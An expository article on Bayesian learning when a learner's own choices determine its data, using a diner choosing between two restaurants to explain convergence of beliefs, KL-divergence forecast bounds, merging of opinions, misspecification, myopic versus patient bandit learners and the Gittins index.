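# Bayesian Learning When the Learner's Own Choices Determine the Data

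## The setting: a learner that sees only the results of what it does

Bayesian learning uses Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities of rival hypotheses as data come in. In many problems, the learner's own choices help determine which data arrive, whereas textbook treatments usually assume that the learner only observes, as when watching a coin toss. A doctor sees how patients respond to the drug she prescribes, but not how they would have responded to another. A shopkeeper sees sales only at the price he charged. In such problems, the learner's beliefs guide the choices that help determine the data, and the data then change those beliefs.

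Statisticians study this setting as adaptively collected data, economists as endogenous data or optimal experimentation, and engineers as adaptive control. All three groups ask when such a learner comes to hold correct beliefs, and what those beliefs are correct about. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, gave an early general answer for a learner who can give up reward now for information that raises reward later. Under general conditions the learner's beliefs converge, but they may not converge to the truth, and in some problems even an optimal strategy leaves the truth undiscovered. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, found that whether the learner eventually attains the highest possible payoff depends on local properties of the payoff function, such as its smoothness.

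### The repeated problem

*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) sets out the problem in a form that fits many applications. In each period, the learner holds a belief and chooses an action. Nature draws an outcome from a probability distribution that depends on the action and stays the same from period to period. The learner sees the outcome, receives a utility that depends on the action and the outcome, and updates its belief. It knows its utility function but not the outcome distributions, and it never sees what outcomes other actions would have produced.

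This section and those that follow use one small example. A diner eats out every evening at one of two restaurants, the Anchor or the Bell. Each meal is either good (utility 1) or bad (utility 0). She is sure that the Anchor's probability of serving a good meal is either 0.5 or 0.6, and that the Bell's is either 0.3 or 0.9. The true probabilities are 0.6 for the Anchor and 0.9 for the Bell, so the Bell is much better.

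A *model* is a hypothesis that gives, for every action, a probability distribution over outcomes. The diner has four models, one for each pairing of an Anchor figure with a Bell figure. Her *prior* is the probability she gives each model before seeing any data, here 1/4, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives each after seeing the data. The prior has *full support* if it gives positive probability to every model in the class or, where the models form a continuum, to every neighbourhood of every model. The diner's prior has full support, but it would not if she had ruled out the figure 0.9 for the Bell from the start. Bayes' rule could then never raise the probability of that figure above zero.

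*Correct specification* means that some model in the class gives the true outcome distribution for every action. The diner meets this condition too, because the pair (0.6, 0.9) is among her four models. If the Bell's true figure had been 0.7, she would have been *misspecified*. Full support, by contrast, concerns only how the learner spreads probability over the models in its class. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) stress in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that a Bayesian cannot guarantee correct specification by including every possible truth in a prior, because this is impossible even in theory. Under the standard rules, they add, a hypothesis formulated later always keeps probability zero.

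### The posterior, and why the rule for choosing cancels

Write $a_\tau$ for the action in period $\tau$, $y_\tau$ for its outcome, $q_\theta(y\mid a)$ for the probability of outcome $y$ after action $a$ under model $\theta$, and $\mu_0$ for the prior. The learner picks its action by some rule, possibly with a random element, which gives action $a_\tau$ the probability $r(a_\tau\mid h_{\tau-1})$ after the history $h_{\tau-1}$ of earlier actions and outcomes. Under model $\theta$, the probability of everything that has happened up to period $t$ is a product with two factors for each period:

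$$\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} r(a_\tau\mid h_{\tau-1})\; q_\theta(y_\tau\mid a_\tau).$$

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior probability of $\theta$ and divides by the sum of the same expression over all models. The factors $r$ do not contain $\theta$. They are identical in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so they cancel:

$$\mu_t(\theta)=\frac{\mu_0(\theta)\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} q_\theta(y_\tau\mid a_\tau)}{\sum_{\theta'}\mu_0(\theta')\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} q_{\theta'}(y_\tau\mid a_\tau)}.$$

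For a continuum of models, an integral replaces the sum. The learner reaches the same posterior as it would have if someone else had fixed the same list of actions in advance.

For the simplest choice, whether to stop or continue an experiment, *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the principle to the statistician George Barnard in the late 1940s. Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026), in *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments*, applied it to 61 online experiments that the fashion retailer ASOS had ended by an undisclosed stopping rule. Because the posterior does not depend on the rule, they could estimate the effects without knowing it.

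The cancellation requires that, given the recorded history, the choice carry no further information about which model is true. A learner that acts only on its own data, plus perhaps a coin toss, always meets this condition, because it cannot condition on a truth it does not know. If the diner goes to the Bell because a local whispered something to her, the whisper is part of the data and she must update on it too, but her decision to go adds no further information. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) makes the same point in causal language, saying that a learner should treat its own actions as interventions on the world and draw no inference from the actions themselves.

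Choosing one's own data does not bias the updating, in the sense that beliefs are right on average over the prior, but individual learners can still be misled. Suppose the diner begins at the Bell and has a bad meal. A bad meal has probability 0.7 there if the Bell's figure is 0.3, and 0.1 if it is 0.9, so her odds move to seven to one in favour of the Bell being poor. Now take a hundred diners like her, in towns that match her prior, so that fifty have a poor Bell and fifty a good one. On the first evening, 35 of the first group and 5 of the second eat badly. Of these 40 diners, 5 live near a good Bell, which is one in eight, exactly the probability that each of them gives to it. But those five wrongly think their Bell is probably poor, and if they never go back, they will never see the evidence that would correct them.

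Plain averages do worse because they are biased downwards. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that a learner that favours options with good records keeps sampling an option after a lucky start, so the average falls back towards the true value. After an unlucky start, the learner drops the option and the average stays low. Across many diners near a good Bell, the share of good meals in each diner's record therefore averages less than 0.9.

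Du, Nair and Janson (2025), in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data*, prove that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate for a learner choosing among separate options. The result requires mild conditions on the prior, and the number of observations of *every* option must grow without limit. The diner who leaves the Bell after one evening does not meet the second condition. She will only ever have one observation of the Bell, so her prior opinion of it will always influence her belief.

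### How quickly the data separate two models

The rule for choosing has vanished from the formula, but the actions themselves remain in it, and they decide which models the data can tell apart. The measure of this is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler): the expected log-likelihood advantage, per observation, of the true distribution over a model's distribution. For an outcome that is good with true probability $p$ and with probability $\theta$ under the model, it is

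$$p\log\frac{p}{\theta}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\theta},$$

which is zero only if $\theta=p$. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, since exchanging $p$ and $\theta$ generally changes its value.

An evening at the Bell yields on average 0.79 units of evidence (in natural logarithms) against the figure 0.3. Starting from even odds, about six evenings would bring the odds for the true figure to a hundred to one. An evening at the Anchor yields only 0.02 units against the figure 0.5, because 0.5 and 0.6 are close, so reaching the same odds takes about 230 evenings. An evening at the Anchor yields no evidence about whether the Bell is good or poor. Esponda and colleagues show that, in the long run, the posterior concentrates on models whose KL divergence is close to the smallest available. This divergence weights each action by the share of periods in which the learner has taken it, so an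 action with zero weight cannot count against any model.

KL divergence also makes the notion of full support more precise. When the class of models is infinite-dimensional, a prior can be spread densely over it and still put no probability on the models whose KL divergence from the truth is small. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) recounts examples of this kind from the 1980s, in which Bayesian updating cannot recover the truth.

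### How the learner chooses

To choose an action, the learner needs a forecast for each one. Its *predictive distribution* for an action gives the probability of each possible next outcome, averaged over the models with each model weighted by its posterior probability. At the start, the diner's predictive probability of a good meal is 0.55 at the Anchor (the average of 0.5 and 0.6) and 0.6 at the Bell. After one bad meal at the Bell, the probability there falls to 7/8 × 0.3 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.375.

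A *myopic* learner maximizes expected utility in the current period and gives no weight to information for later use. A *patient* learner also counts what an outcome will teach it. With a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much next period's utility is worth today, the value $W$ of holding belief $\mu$ satisfies

$$W(\mu)=\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,y)+\delta\,W(\mu')\right],$$

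where $u$ is the utility, $\mu'$ is the belief after seeing $y$, and the expectation uses the predictive distribution. Setting $\delta=0$ gives the myopic learner.

After her bad meal at the Bell, a myopic diner goes to the Anchor, because her chance of a good meal is 0.55 there and 0.375 at the Bell. A patient diner may well go back to the Bell. Her chance of a good meal that evening is 0.175 lower than at the Anchor, but if the Bell is good after all, her chance is at least 0.3 higher on every later evening.

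*A Note on Self-confirming Equilibrium and Stochastic Control* (Battigalli and Lanzani, 2016) shows how far patience helps in a similar two-action problem. A safe action always pays 2. A risky one pays 3 or nothing, and the chance of the 3 is either 1/2 or 5/6. A myopic learner takes the risky action as long as the probability it assigns to the lower chance is below 1/2. A patient learner's threshold is higher and rises with the discount factor. Once belief crosses the threshold, the learner switches to the safe action, learns nothing more, and so never switches back. An unlucky early run can therefore make even a patient learner permanently abandon the risky action when it is the better one.

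A *played action* is one the learner takes infinitely often, and an *abandoned action* is one it takes only finitely often, possibly never. A played action can still become increasingly rare. If a diner goes to the Bell on the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th evenings, and keeps doubling forever, the Bell is a played action even though the share of her evenings spent there shrinks to zero.

### Four things that may converge

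The myopic diner's first meal at the Bell is bad one time in ten. When it is, her forecast for the Bell is 0.375. Her forecast for the Anchor can never fall below 0.5, because none of her models gives a lower probability. She therefore eats at the Anchor for the rest of her life, however the meals there turn out. There are four different answers to the question of whether she has learned.

**The posterior settles down.** As she keeps eating at the Anchor, the probability she gives to the figure 0.5 slowly falls towards zero, while her beliefs about the Bell stay as they were after the first evening. In the limit she gives probability 7/8 to the model (0.6, 0.3) and 1/8 to the model (0.6, 0.9). Battigalli and Lanzani prove that an action leaves a belief unchanged exactly when all models with positive probability give the same distribution for what the learner will see. Such an action is *uninformative*,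 as eating at the Anchor is at her limit belief. Misspecification can prevent the posterior from settling. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a learner watches tosses of a fair coin but considers only 1/4 and 3/4 as possible chances of heads, and its belief swings forever between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other.

**Forecasts for played actions become correct.** The diner's predictive probability of a good meal at the Anchor approaches the true value, 0.6. This happens whatever her luck there, because a general theorem guarantees that the forecasts of a correctly specified learner with full support become correct for every action it takes infinitely often.

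The diner does not identify the true model. Whatever happens at the Anchor, the true model keeps probability 1/8 and the false one 7/8. Esponda and Pouzo distinguish *weak identification*, which requires the best-fitting models to make the same predictions for the actions the learner actually takes, from *identification*, which requires this for all actions. The diner has only weak identification. Her forecast for the Bell stays at 0.375, while the true value is 0.9.

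**The learner ends up taking the best action.** This fails too, and the diner misses three good meals in every ten evenings. But a learner can take the best action without identification. If the Bell had been poor, a diner with the same first evening would hold the same limiting belief, with the same unresolved doubt of one in eight, and would be eating at the right restaurant. Neither diner can ever learn from what she sees at the Anchor whether the Bell is poor.

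### An observer who sees every option

Suppose the diner has a neighbour with the same four models and the same prior, who reads an accurate report of one meal at each restaurant every evening, wherever he eats. His posterior contains a factor for both restaurants in every period. Each of his three false models is wrong about at least one restaurant, so each has a positive KL divergence every evening. The divergence is 0.02 if the model is wrong only about the Anchor, 0.79 if only about the Bell, and 0.81 if about both. Esponda and Pouzo show in general that when data arrive whatever the learner does, the probability of any set of models that fit clearly worse than the best ones shrinks exponentially. The neighbour's best-fitting model is the true one, so he identifies it.

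A bad report from the Bell on the first evening lowers his forecast to 0.375, just as the bad meal lowered hers, and he too eats at the Anchor the next night. But he keeps getting reports from the Bell while he eats there. Two good reports in a row, which have probability 0.81, raise his forecast to about 0.64, above the best the Anchor can offer, so he switches to the Bell. Being myopic does him no harm, since where he eats has no effect on what he learns.

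## The general guarantee: correct forecasts for actions taken without end

The diner never sees her neighbour's reports and may stay wrong about the Bell for life, but her forecasts for the Anchor, where she keeps eating, become correct. This follows from a general result. Suppose the true model has prior probability $w>0$, and let each period's forecast error be the KL divergence between the true outcome distribution of the chosen action and the learner's predictive distribution for that action. The expected sum of these errors over infinitely many periods is at most $\log(1/w)$. This bound holds for any rule for choosing actions that uses only the learner's own record and possibly a coin toss.

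The bound comes from sequence prediction theory. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, derives it for a forecaster that observes but does not act. The same argument works for a learner that acts, because the choice rule cancels out of the posterior.

### The proof

Call the true model $\theta^*$, so that $\mu_0(\theta^*)=w$. Let $p(y\mid a)$ be the true probability of outcome $y$ after action $a$, and $m_t(y\mid a)$ the learner's predictive probability in period $t$. For a single period, Bayes' rule reads

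$$\mu_t(\theta^*)=\mu_{t-1}(\theta^*)\,\frac{p(y_t\mid a_t)}{m_t(y_t\mid a_t)}.$$

An outcome that was likelier than the learner thought raises the probability of the true model, and an outcome that was less likely lowers it. Take logarithms and add up periods 1 to $n$. All the intermediate posteriors cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid a_t)}{m_t(y_t\mid a_t)}=\log\mu_n(\theta^*)-\log w\;\le\;\log\frac1w.$$

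The inequality holds on every possible history, because a probability never exceeds 1 and its logarithm therefore never exceeds 0.

Now average over the outcomes. Once the history and the action are fixed, the expected value of $\log(p/m_t)$ under the true distribution is exactly the KL divergence $D_t$ of the learner's forecast for that action. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}D_t\right]\le\log\frac1w.$$

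The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so the bound covers an infinite future too.

The chain rule splits a total divergence into one-period divergences. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Asymptotics of Continuous Bayes for Non-i.i.d. Sources*, apply it to data that depend on the past and whose distribution changes over time. A learner's outcomes are data of this kind, because each outcome depends on an action that depends on everything the learner has seen.

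Every mistaken forecast raises the log-probability of the true model, on average, by the size of the mistake. That log-probability starts at $\log w$ and cannot rise above zero, so the expected total of the mistakes is at most $-\log w$. The diner's four models each have prior probability 1/4, so her expected total is at most 1.39 *nats* (units of evidence in natural logarithms). Her first forecast gives a good meal at the Bell probability 0.6 when the true probability is 0.9, which is a mistake of 0.23 nats. The log-probability rises only on average, and if that first meal is bad, the probability of the true model falls from 1/4 to 1/16.

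### How many forecasts can be badly wrong

KL divergence is hard to picture, but it bounds *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a meal that is either good or bad, total variation is the difference between the two probabilities of a good meal. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence. A forecast that is off by more than 0.1 therefore has a KL divergence above 0.02.

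Take a learner that gave the truth a prior probability of only 0.01. Its expected total is at most $\log 100\approx4.6$ nats. Since each bad forecast uses more than 0.02 nats, the expected number of periods with an error above 0.1 is at most $4.6/0.02$, or about 230. In general, the expected number of periods with an error above $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$\frac{\log(1/w)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The limit depends much more on the precision required than on the prior. Cutting the prior probability of the truth from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples the limit, to about 690 periods. Requiring errors below 0.01 instead of 0.1 multiplies the limit by a hundred.

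The limit is often higher than it needs to be. For the diner it is 69 evenings, but two good meals in a row at the Bell, which have probability 0.81, already bring her forecast there to 0.84. The limit also doesn't set a date by which the bad forecasts must end. If a learner first tries an action in its ten-thousandth period, its forecast for that action may be as poor as any it made in the first period.

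If a sum of non-negative terms has a finite expectation, then with probability one the sum is finite and its terms tend to zero. The learner's forecast for the action it is about to take therefore converges to the truth.

The same follows for expected utility. Leike notes that, for a quantity between 0 and 1, the expectations under two distributions differ by no more than their total variation. If utilities lie in a range of width $U$, the learner's error about the expected utility of its chosen action is at most $U$ times the total variation, so it too goes to zero. Averaged over the first $n$ periods, the expected error is at most

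$$U\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/w)}{2n}}.$$

With $w=0.01$ this is 15% of the range after 100 periods and 1.5% after 10,000. Gossner and Tomala (2008), in *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning*, similarly bound the average forecast error using KL divergence and apply the result to the payoff lost while learning in sequential decisions.

The utilities must be bounded. If a false model assigns infinite expected utility to a gamble, the learner's expected utility for that gamble is also infinite as long as the model keeps any positive probability, even if the learner's forecasts are almost perfect. The result applies only to one period's utility, and the section on universal agents covers the convergence of long-run value.

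### Actions taken more and more rarely

The bound sums divergences over all periods, so it covers even those in which the learner takes a rare action. If the diner goes to the Bell on evenings 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, her forecasts on those evenings must also converge. With finitely many models and actions, the probability of any model that mispredicts an action taken without end goes to zero, a stronger result that can be shown by a direct argument.

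Suppose each action has a pile of cards with its outcomes written on them in advance, and the learner turns over the next card in a pile whenever it takes that action. The learner chooses when to turn a card but not what is on it, so the cards in each pile are independent draws from that action's true distribution.

If a model is wrong about an action the learner keeps taking, then by the law of large numbers, after $k$ cards from that action's pile, the truth has a log-likelihood advantage over the model of about $k$ times the KL divergence between them. This advantage grows without limit, and evidence from other actions cannot cancel it. That evidence is neutral for any action where the model agrees with the truth. For any other action, it is finite if the learner abandons the action, and grows without limit in favour of the truth if the learner keeps taking it. The odds against the false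 model therefore grow without limit.

When the data are independent and come from a single source, the posterior converges to the truth if the class is countable, its models are all distinct and the truth has positive prior probability. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* and note that the theorem needs independent data. A learner that chooses its actions loses the full conclusion, as the diner does, but the conclusion still holds for each pile separately.

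Convergence depends on how many times the learner takes the action, not on the share of periods in which she takes it. On the doubling schedule, the diner makes her sixth visit to the Bell on evening 32, and by then the evidence against the figure 0.3 averages more than a hundred to one. Her twentieth visit falls on evening 524,288, more than 1,400 years later, so convergence can be extremely slow.

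The share-weighted KL divergence of the previous section doesn't capture this, because the Bell's share of her evenings goes to zero. Under correct specification, the true model is among those she considers, and no false model can fit the frequent action better, so slowly accumulating evidence from the rare action is enough to decide between them. When every model is wrong, she can end up favoring one that fits the frequent action better despite that evidence.

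If the learner takes an action only finitely often, its forecasts for that action are not guaranteed to become correct. Suppose the diner decides to eat at the Bell five times before judging it. If the Bell is good, there is a 0.8% probability that exactly three of the five meals will be bad, which would leave her with odds of 38 to one that it is poor. More visits would make such a mistake less likely, but no finite number would rule it out.

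However, bad luck is unlikely to lower the true model's posterior very far. Leike shows that the ratio of the learner's probability for the data to the true probability is a martingale under the truth, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. The ratio starts at 1 and is never negative, so by a standard inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most one in ten. The true model's posterior is $w$ divided by this ratio, so the chance that it ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is also at most one in ten.

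### Why overrating corrects itself and underrating does not

Suppose the learner is myopic and has finitely many models and actions. In the long run its posterior converges, and its expected utility for every action it keeps playing equals the true one. If it plays several actions forever, they all have the same true utility, because each repeatedly has the highest expected utility. Call this utility $V$.

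The learner must expect at most $V$ from every action it has abandoned, because otherwise it would take that action. If an abandoned action is actually better than $V$, the learner underestimates it. Every lasting mistake that reduces the learner's utility is therefore an underestimate.

A learner can also overrate an action forever, but only where the error does no harm. For example, a learner that earns 0.6 may always believe that another action yields 0.4 when it yields 0.2. If it believed the action yielded 0.7, it would try the action and, if it kept doing so, would soon discover the error.

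The diner can overrate or underrate the Bell. In a town where the Bell is poor, her opening forecast of 0.6 is twice the true figure, which is why she goes there. She cannot keep eating there forever, because her forecast would approach 0.3, and she never expects less than 0.5 from the Anchor. In a town where the Bell is good, a bad first meal makes her underrate it, and she never goes back.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) turns this asymmetry into an exact condition. Its greedy learner starts with a finite class of possible lists of mean utilities, one of which is true. It picks the list that best fits its data and takes the best action on that list, rather than averaging over a posterior. A *decoy* is a false list that gives the correct mean for its own best action, even though that action is not truly the best.

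If the class contains no decoy, the learner's total shortfall, compared with always taking the best action, grows only logarithmically with time. If there is a decoy and the learner starts with one sample of each action, it has a positive probability of taking the decoy's action forever, so its expected shortfall grows in proportion to time. The theorem's lower bound on that probability can be very small, so the theorem shows that greedy learners can fail but not that they usually do.

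When the true pair is (0.6, 0.9), the pair (0.6, 0.3) is a decoy for the diner. It ranks the Anchor above the Bell and is correct about the Anchor, so nothing she sees at the Anchor can refute it. A town where the Bell is poor has no decoy, because every pair that is correct about the Bell also ranks the Anchor higher.

Knowing how actions are linked can remove a decoy. Suppose the diner knew that the two restaurants rise and fall together, so that only (0.6, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.3) were possible. A bad first meal at the Bell would still send her to the Anchor. But each evening at the Anchor would also provide an average of 0.02 nats of evidence about the Bell, and after about eighty evenings she would typically return to the Bell. Slivkins and colleagues point out that without a decoy, the problem is so easy that almost any sensible rule succeeds.

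### What full support buys in finite and countable classes

The guarantee needs a positive $w$. In a finite or countable class, full support provides this whichever model is true.

In a finite class the learner can also bound the worst case. With equal prior probabilities on $N$ models, the total divergence is at most $\log N$, which is 6.9 nats for a thousand models and 13.8 for a million. In a countably infinite class, the bound is finite whichever model is true, but no single bound covers every model, because the prior probabilities must sum to one and so become arbitrarily small. With prior probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the bound is 0.7 nats if the first model is true and 13.9 if the twentieth is.

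A positive prior probability on the truth also leads to correct forecasts of the whole infinite future, not just the next outcome. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two people who forecast the same infinite sequence of data. They assumed absolute continuity, which means that every event with probability zero for one person also has probability zero for the other. They proved that the forecasts then *merge strongly*, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities, over all events in the infinite future, goes to zero as data accumulate.

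Suppose one forecaster is the learner and the other knows the truth. If the true model has prior probability $w > 0$, the learner's probability for any event is at least $w$ times the true probability. Any event to which the learner assigns probability zero therefore has true probability zero, so the theorem applies.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, proves this by showing that the likelihood ratio between the two forecasters converges to a finite, positive number. Once the ratio has nearly converged, future data can hardly change it. But if the forecasters still disagreed substantially about some future event, we would expect the data to move the ratio again.

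For a learner that acts, "the future" means the one its own rule will produce. The diner who has settled at the Anchor comes to forecast all her future meals there correctly, and her forecasts merge strongly with the truth. Her mistake about the Bell does not affect these forecasts, because she will never eat there again.

### What a continuous class loses

Many learners consider a continuum of models. A diner, for example, may think the chance of a good meal could be anything between 0 and 1. If her prior has a positive density over this range, it has full support but gives each single value probability zero. Then $w=0$ and the bound $\log(1/w)$ is infinite.

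Lattimore and Hutter prove a weaker bound to replace it. Under mild conditions, and for a class with $d$ adjustable parameters, the total expected divergence over $n$ periods grows no faster than $\frac d2\log n$ plus a constant. They explain the logarithmic term by the precision with which a learner can estimate the parameters, typically to within about $1/\sqrt n$ each after $n$ observations. Models within that distance predict almost as well as the truth, and together they have a prior probability of roughly $n^{-d/2}$. This probability takes the place of $w$, and it shrinks as $n$ grows.

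Suppose someone eats at the Anchor every evening and starts with a uniform prior over its quality. The bound is about 4.4 nats for the first 10,000 evenings and 6.7 for the first million. The total grows without limit, but the average per evening goes to zero.

An average error that goes to zero is a weaker guarantee than a finite total error, and the difference matters for rare actions. Leike gives the example of a forecaster that is perfect except in increasingly rare periods, when it assigns probability one half to something certain. Its average error goes to zero, but it never stops making large errors. If a learner took some rare action in exactly those periods, its forecasts for that action would always be wrong, even though its average error went to zero.

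A theorem that Joseph Doob proved in 1949 closes this gap, except possibly for a set of models with total prior probability zero. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full statement and proof. Suppose that the data are independent draws from one model in the class, and that different models give different distributions. If the true model is outside the exceptional set, the posterior concentrates on every neighbourhood of the true model, however small.

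The proof uses the fact that a posterior expectation is a martingale under the learner's own probabilities, so it converges to what the learner would expect after seeing an infinite record. An infinite record of independent draws determines the true distribution through its long-run frequencies. This step fails for actions the learner abandons, because the record of their outcomes is finite. It works for any action the learner takes infinitely often, however rarely, and the learner's beliefs about that action concentrate on the truth, except possibly when the true model lies in a set with prior probability zero. If the actions form a continuum, the learner may never repeat one exactly, and a seller's prices can become less and less informative.

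The theorem may fail for an exceptional set of models that has prior probability zero. In a countable class with full support, this set is empty because every model has positive probability. In a continuous class it may contain models, and Miller acknowledges that the theorem cannot be used to determine whether a given model is among them. Critics add that a badly chosen prior makes the theorem worthless. If the learner puts all its probability on one model, for example, the exceptional set contains every other model. Miller replies that with a well-chosen prior the theorem covers a very large set. In a finite-dimensional class, a prior density that is positive everywhere leaves an exceptional set of zero volume.

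The reply is much weaker for infinite-dimensional classes, such as the class of all distributions on a line. Miller notes that the posterior may then fail on a very large set, even under a prior that seems well chosen. The examples from the 1980s in the previous section illustrate the same danger.

### Strong and weak merging

With a density, the learner also loses strong merging. Suppose the event that the long-run share of good meals at the Anchor is exactly 0.6 has true probability one. A diner whose prior is a density gives this event probability zero at the start and after any finite number of meals, because her updated beliefs still have a density, which gives any single value probability zero. The largest difference between her forecasts and the true probabilities therefore stays at one forever.

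Her forecasts do *merge weakly*, which means that for any fixed number of future meals, they approach the true probabilities. Leike's example is Laplace's rule. Under a uniform prior, the forecast probability that the next meal is good, after $k$ good meals out of $n$, is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which converges to the true chance whatever it is. Leike also reports that no forecaster can merge strongly with every possible value of the chance, because that would take a positive prior probability on each value between 0 and 1, and there are too many of them.

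Two learners with different densities can nevertheless merge strongly with each other. QuantEcon simulates a sceptic and an optimist who watch tosses of a coin with a 65% chance of heads. At first, the sceptic gives heads a probability of 0.11 and the optimist gives it 0.89. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about 0.01. The largest difference between their forecasts over the whole future has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23 and continues towards zero. Yet neither ever merges strongly with the truth, so agreement between Bayesians does not show that they are right about everything.

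The loss is slight for most decisions, because an exact long-run frequency cannot be observed in any finite number of meals and so cannot affect the utility of any single period.

### When the prior rules out the truth

A density gives the true model probability zero but still gives probability to models near it. A learner who has ruled out every model near the true one is much worse off. Suppose a diner is sure that the Bell's chance of a good meal is either 0.6 or 0.7, when it is 0.9. She expects at least 0.6 from the Bell and less than that from the Anchor, so she eats at the Bell every evening. This is the right choice, and it gives her unlimited evidence about the Bell.

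Her forecast still rises only towards 0.7, because it is an average of 0.6 and 0.7, so she is always wrong by more than 0.2. Each evening adds at least 0.116 nats to her total divergence. After 40 evenings the total has passed 4.6 nats, the limit for a diner who had given the truth a prior probability of one in a hundred, and it keeps growing without end.

Her beliefs at least settle down, unlike those of the learner in the previous section who considered only 1/4 and 3/4 for a fair coin. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2023), in *Pathwise concentration bounds for Bayesian beliefs*, give a version of that example without chance, in which the data alternate between 1 and 0, so the odds alternate between even and three to one in favour of 3/4. The section on misspecified learners covers which models a learner comes to favour when all of them are wrong, and when beliefs cycle.

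Adding the missing model as soon as someone thinks of it is not enough to guarantee correct forecasts. Sterkenburg and de Heide examine several proposals for adding new hypotheses, and none ensures that forecasts converge to the truth once the true hypothesis is included. The danger is an endless stream of false hypotheses, each made to fit the data already seen. In their own version, Sterkenburg and de Heide limit the prior probability that new hypotheses can receive and give them no credit for fitting old data. With these two restrictions, a true hypothesis added late does lead to correct forecasts.

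## Two options of unknown quality

A learner whose prior has full support and whose model is correctly specified can still have a large chance of permanently abandoning the better of two options. In the simplest example, option A succeeds with probability 0.5 in every period, and the learner knows this. Option B succeeds with probability 0.7, but the learner starts with a uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A success has utility 1 and a failure 0. Statisticians call this a *bandit* problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

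### How often a myopic learner drops the better option

After $s$ successes and $f$ failures with B, the learner's predictive probability of another success is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, by Laplace's rule. This is at least 0.5 exactly when $s\ge f$. A myopic learner that takes B when the two options look equal therefore stays with B until failures first outnumber successes, then switches to A. Outcomes with A don't change the learner's estimate of B, so it never goes back.

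To find the probability of this, follow the lead $s-f$. It starts at 0, rises by one with probability 0.7 and falls by one with probability 0.3, and the learner drops B when the lead first reaches $-1$. Let $r$ be the probability that the lead ever falls one level below its present value. Either the next trial fails, which is enough by itself, or it succeeds, and the lead must then fall by one level twice. Each of those falls has probability $r$, so

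$$r=0.3+0.7\,r^2.$$

The equation has two solutions, $r=1$ and $r=3/7$. The lead gains 0.4 per trial on average, so by the law of large numbers it goes to infinity. This rules out $r=1$, which would make the lead certain to fall one level, then another, without end. Therefore $r=3/7$, or about 43%.

Most of the risk of dropping B comes at the start. The first trial fails 30% of the time, and the chance of having dropped B reaches 39% by the fifth trial. A learner that still chooses B after the first few trials will probably never drop it.

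By the same argument, if B's true rate $\theta$ is above 0.5, the learner drops B with probability $(1-\theta)/\theta$. This is about 11% when $\theta$ is 0.9 and about 96% when $\theta$ is 0.51. If B is no better than A, the learner is certain to drop it, which is the self-correction of overrated actions described in the previous section.

The learner can work all this out before it begins. Averaging over the uniform prior, the probability that B is better and that the learner will nevertheless drop it is

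$$\int_{1/2}^{1}\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\,d\theta=\log 2-\frac12\approx 0.19.$$

B is better than A with prior probability one half, so the learner expects to lose B in 39% of the cases where B is better. Because it is myopic, it switches after a single failure, even though it still gives B a one in four chance of being better than A.

The expected loss is smaller than these figures suggest, because when the learner drops an option better than A, that option is usually only slightly better. Averaged over the prior, earnings per period are 0.625 for a learner that knows B's rate, about 0.597 in the long run for the myopic learner, and 0.5 for one that always takes A.

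### The Gittins index

A patient learner with discount factor $\delta$ will accept some early failures for the sake of what it may discover. When there are several unknown options, it is hard to calculate how many failures the learner should accept, because the value of trying one option seems to depend on what the learner knows about all the others. In 1974, John Gittins and David Jones showed that the problem splits into separate calculations, one for each option.

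The *Gittins index* of an option is the highest expected reward per unit of time that the learner can get from it, with both reward and time discounted, if it may stop whenever it likes:

$$G=\sup_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\delta^t u_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\delta^t\right]}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility from trial $t$ of the option, counting from zero, and $\tau$ is a stopping rule that uses only the outcomes so far. *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index* (2024) explains that the best such rule is to stop when the index first drops below its starting value.

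Being able to stop can raise an option's index above its expected immediate reward. Suppose an option either always succeeds or never does, with equal probability. The learner tries it once, continues forever after a success and stops after a failure. The expected discounted reward is $\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta}$ and the expected discounted time is $\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1-\delta}+\frac12$. The index is their ratio, $1/(2-\delta)$. With $\delta=0.9$ the index is 0.91, although the chance of success on the first trial is only 0.5. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, call the difference between the index and the expected immediate reward, here 0.41, the learning component. It is zero for a myopic learner, who has $\delta=0$.

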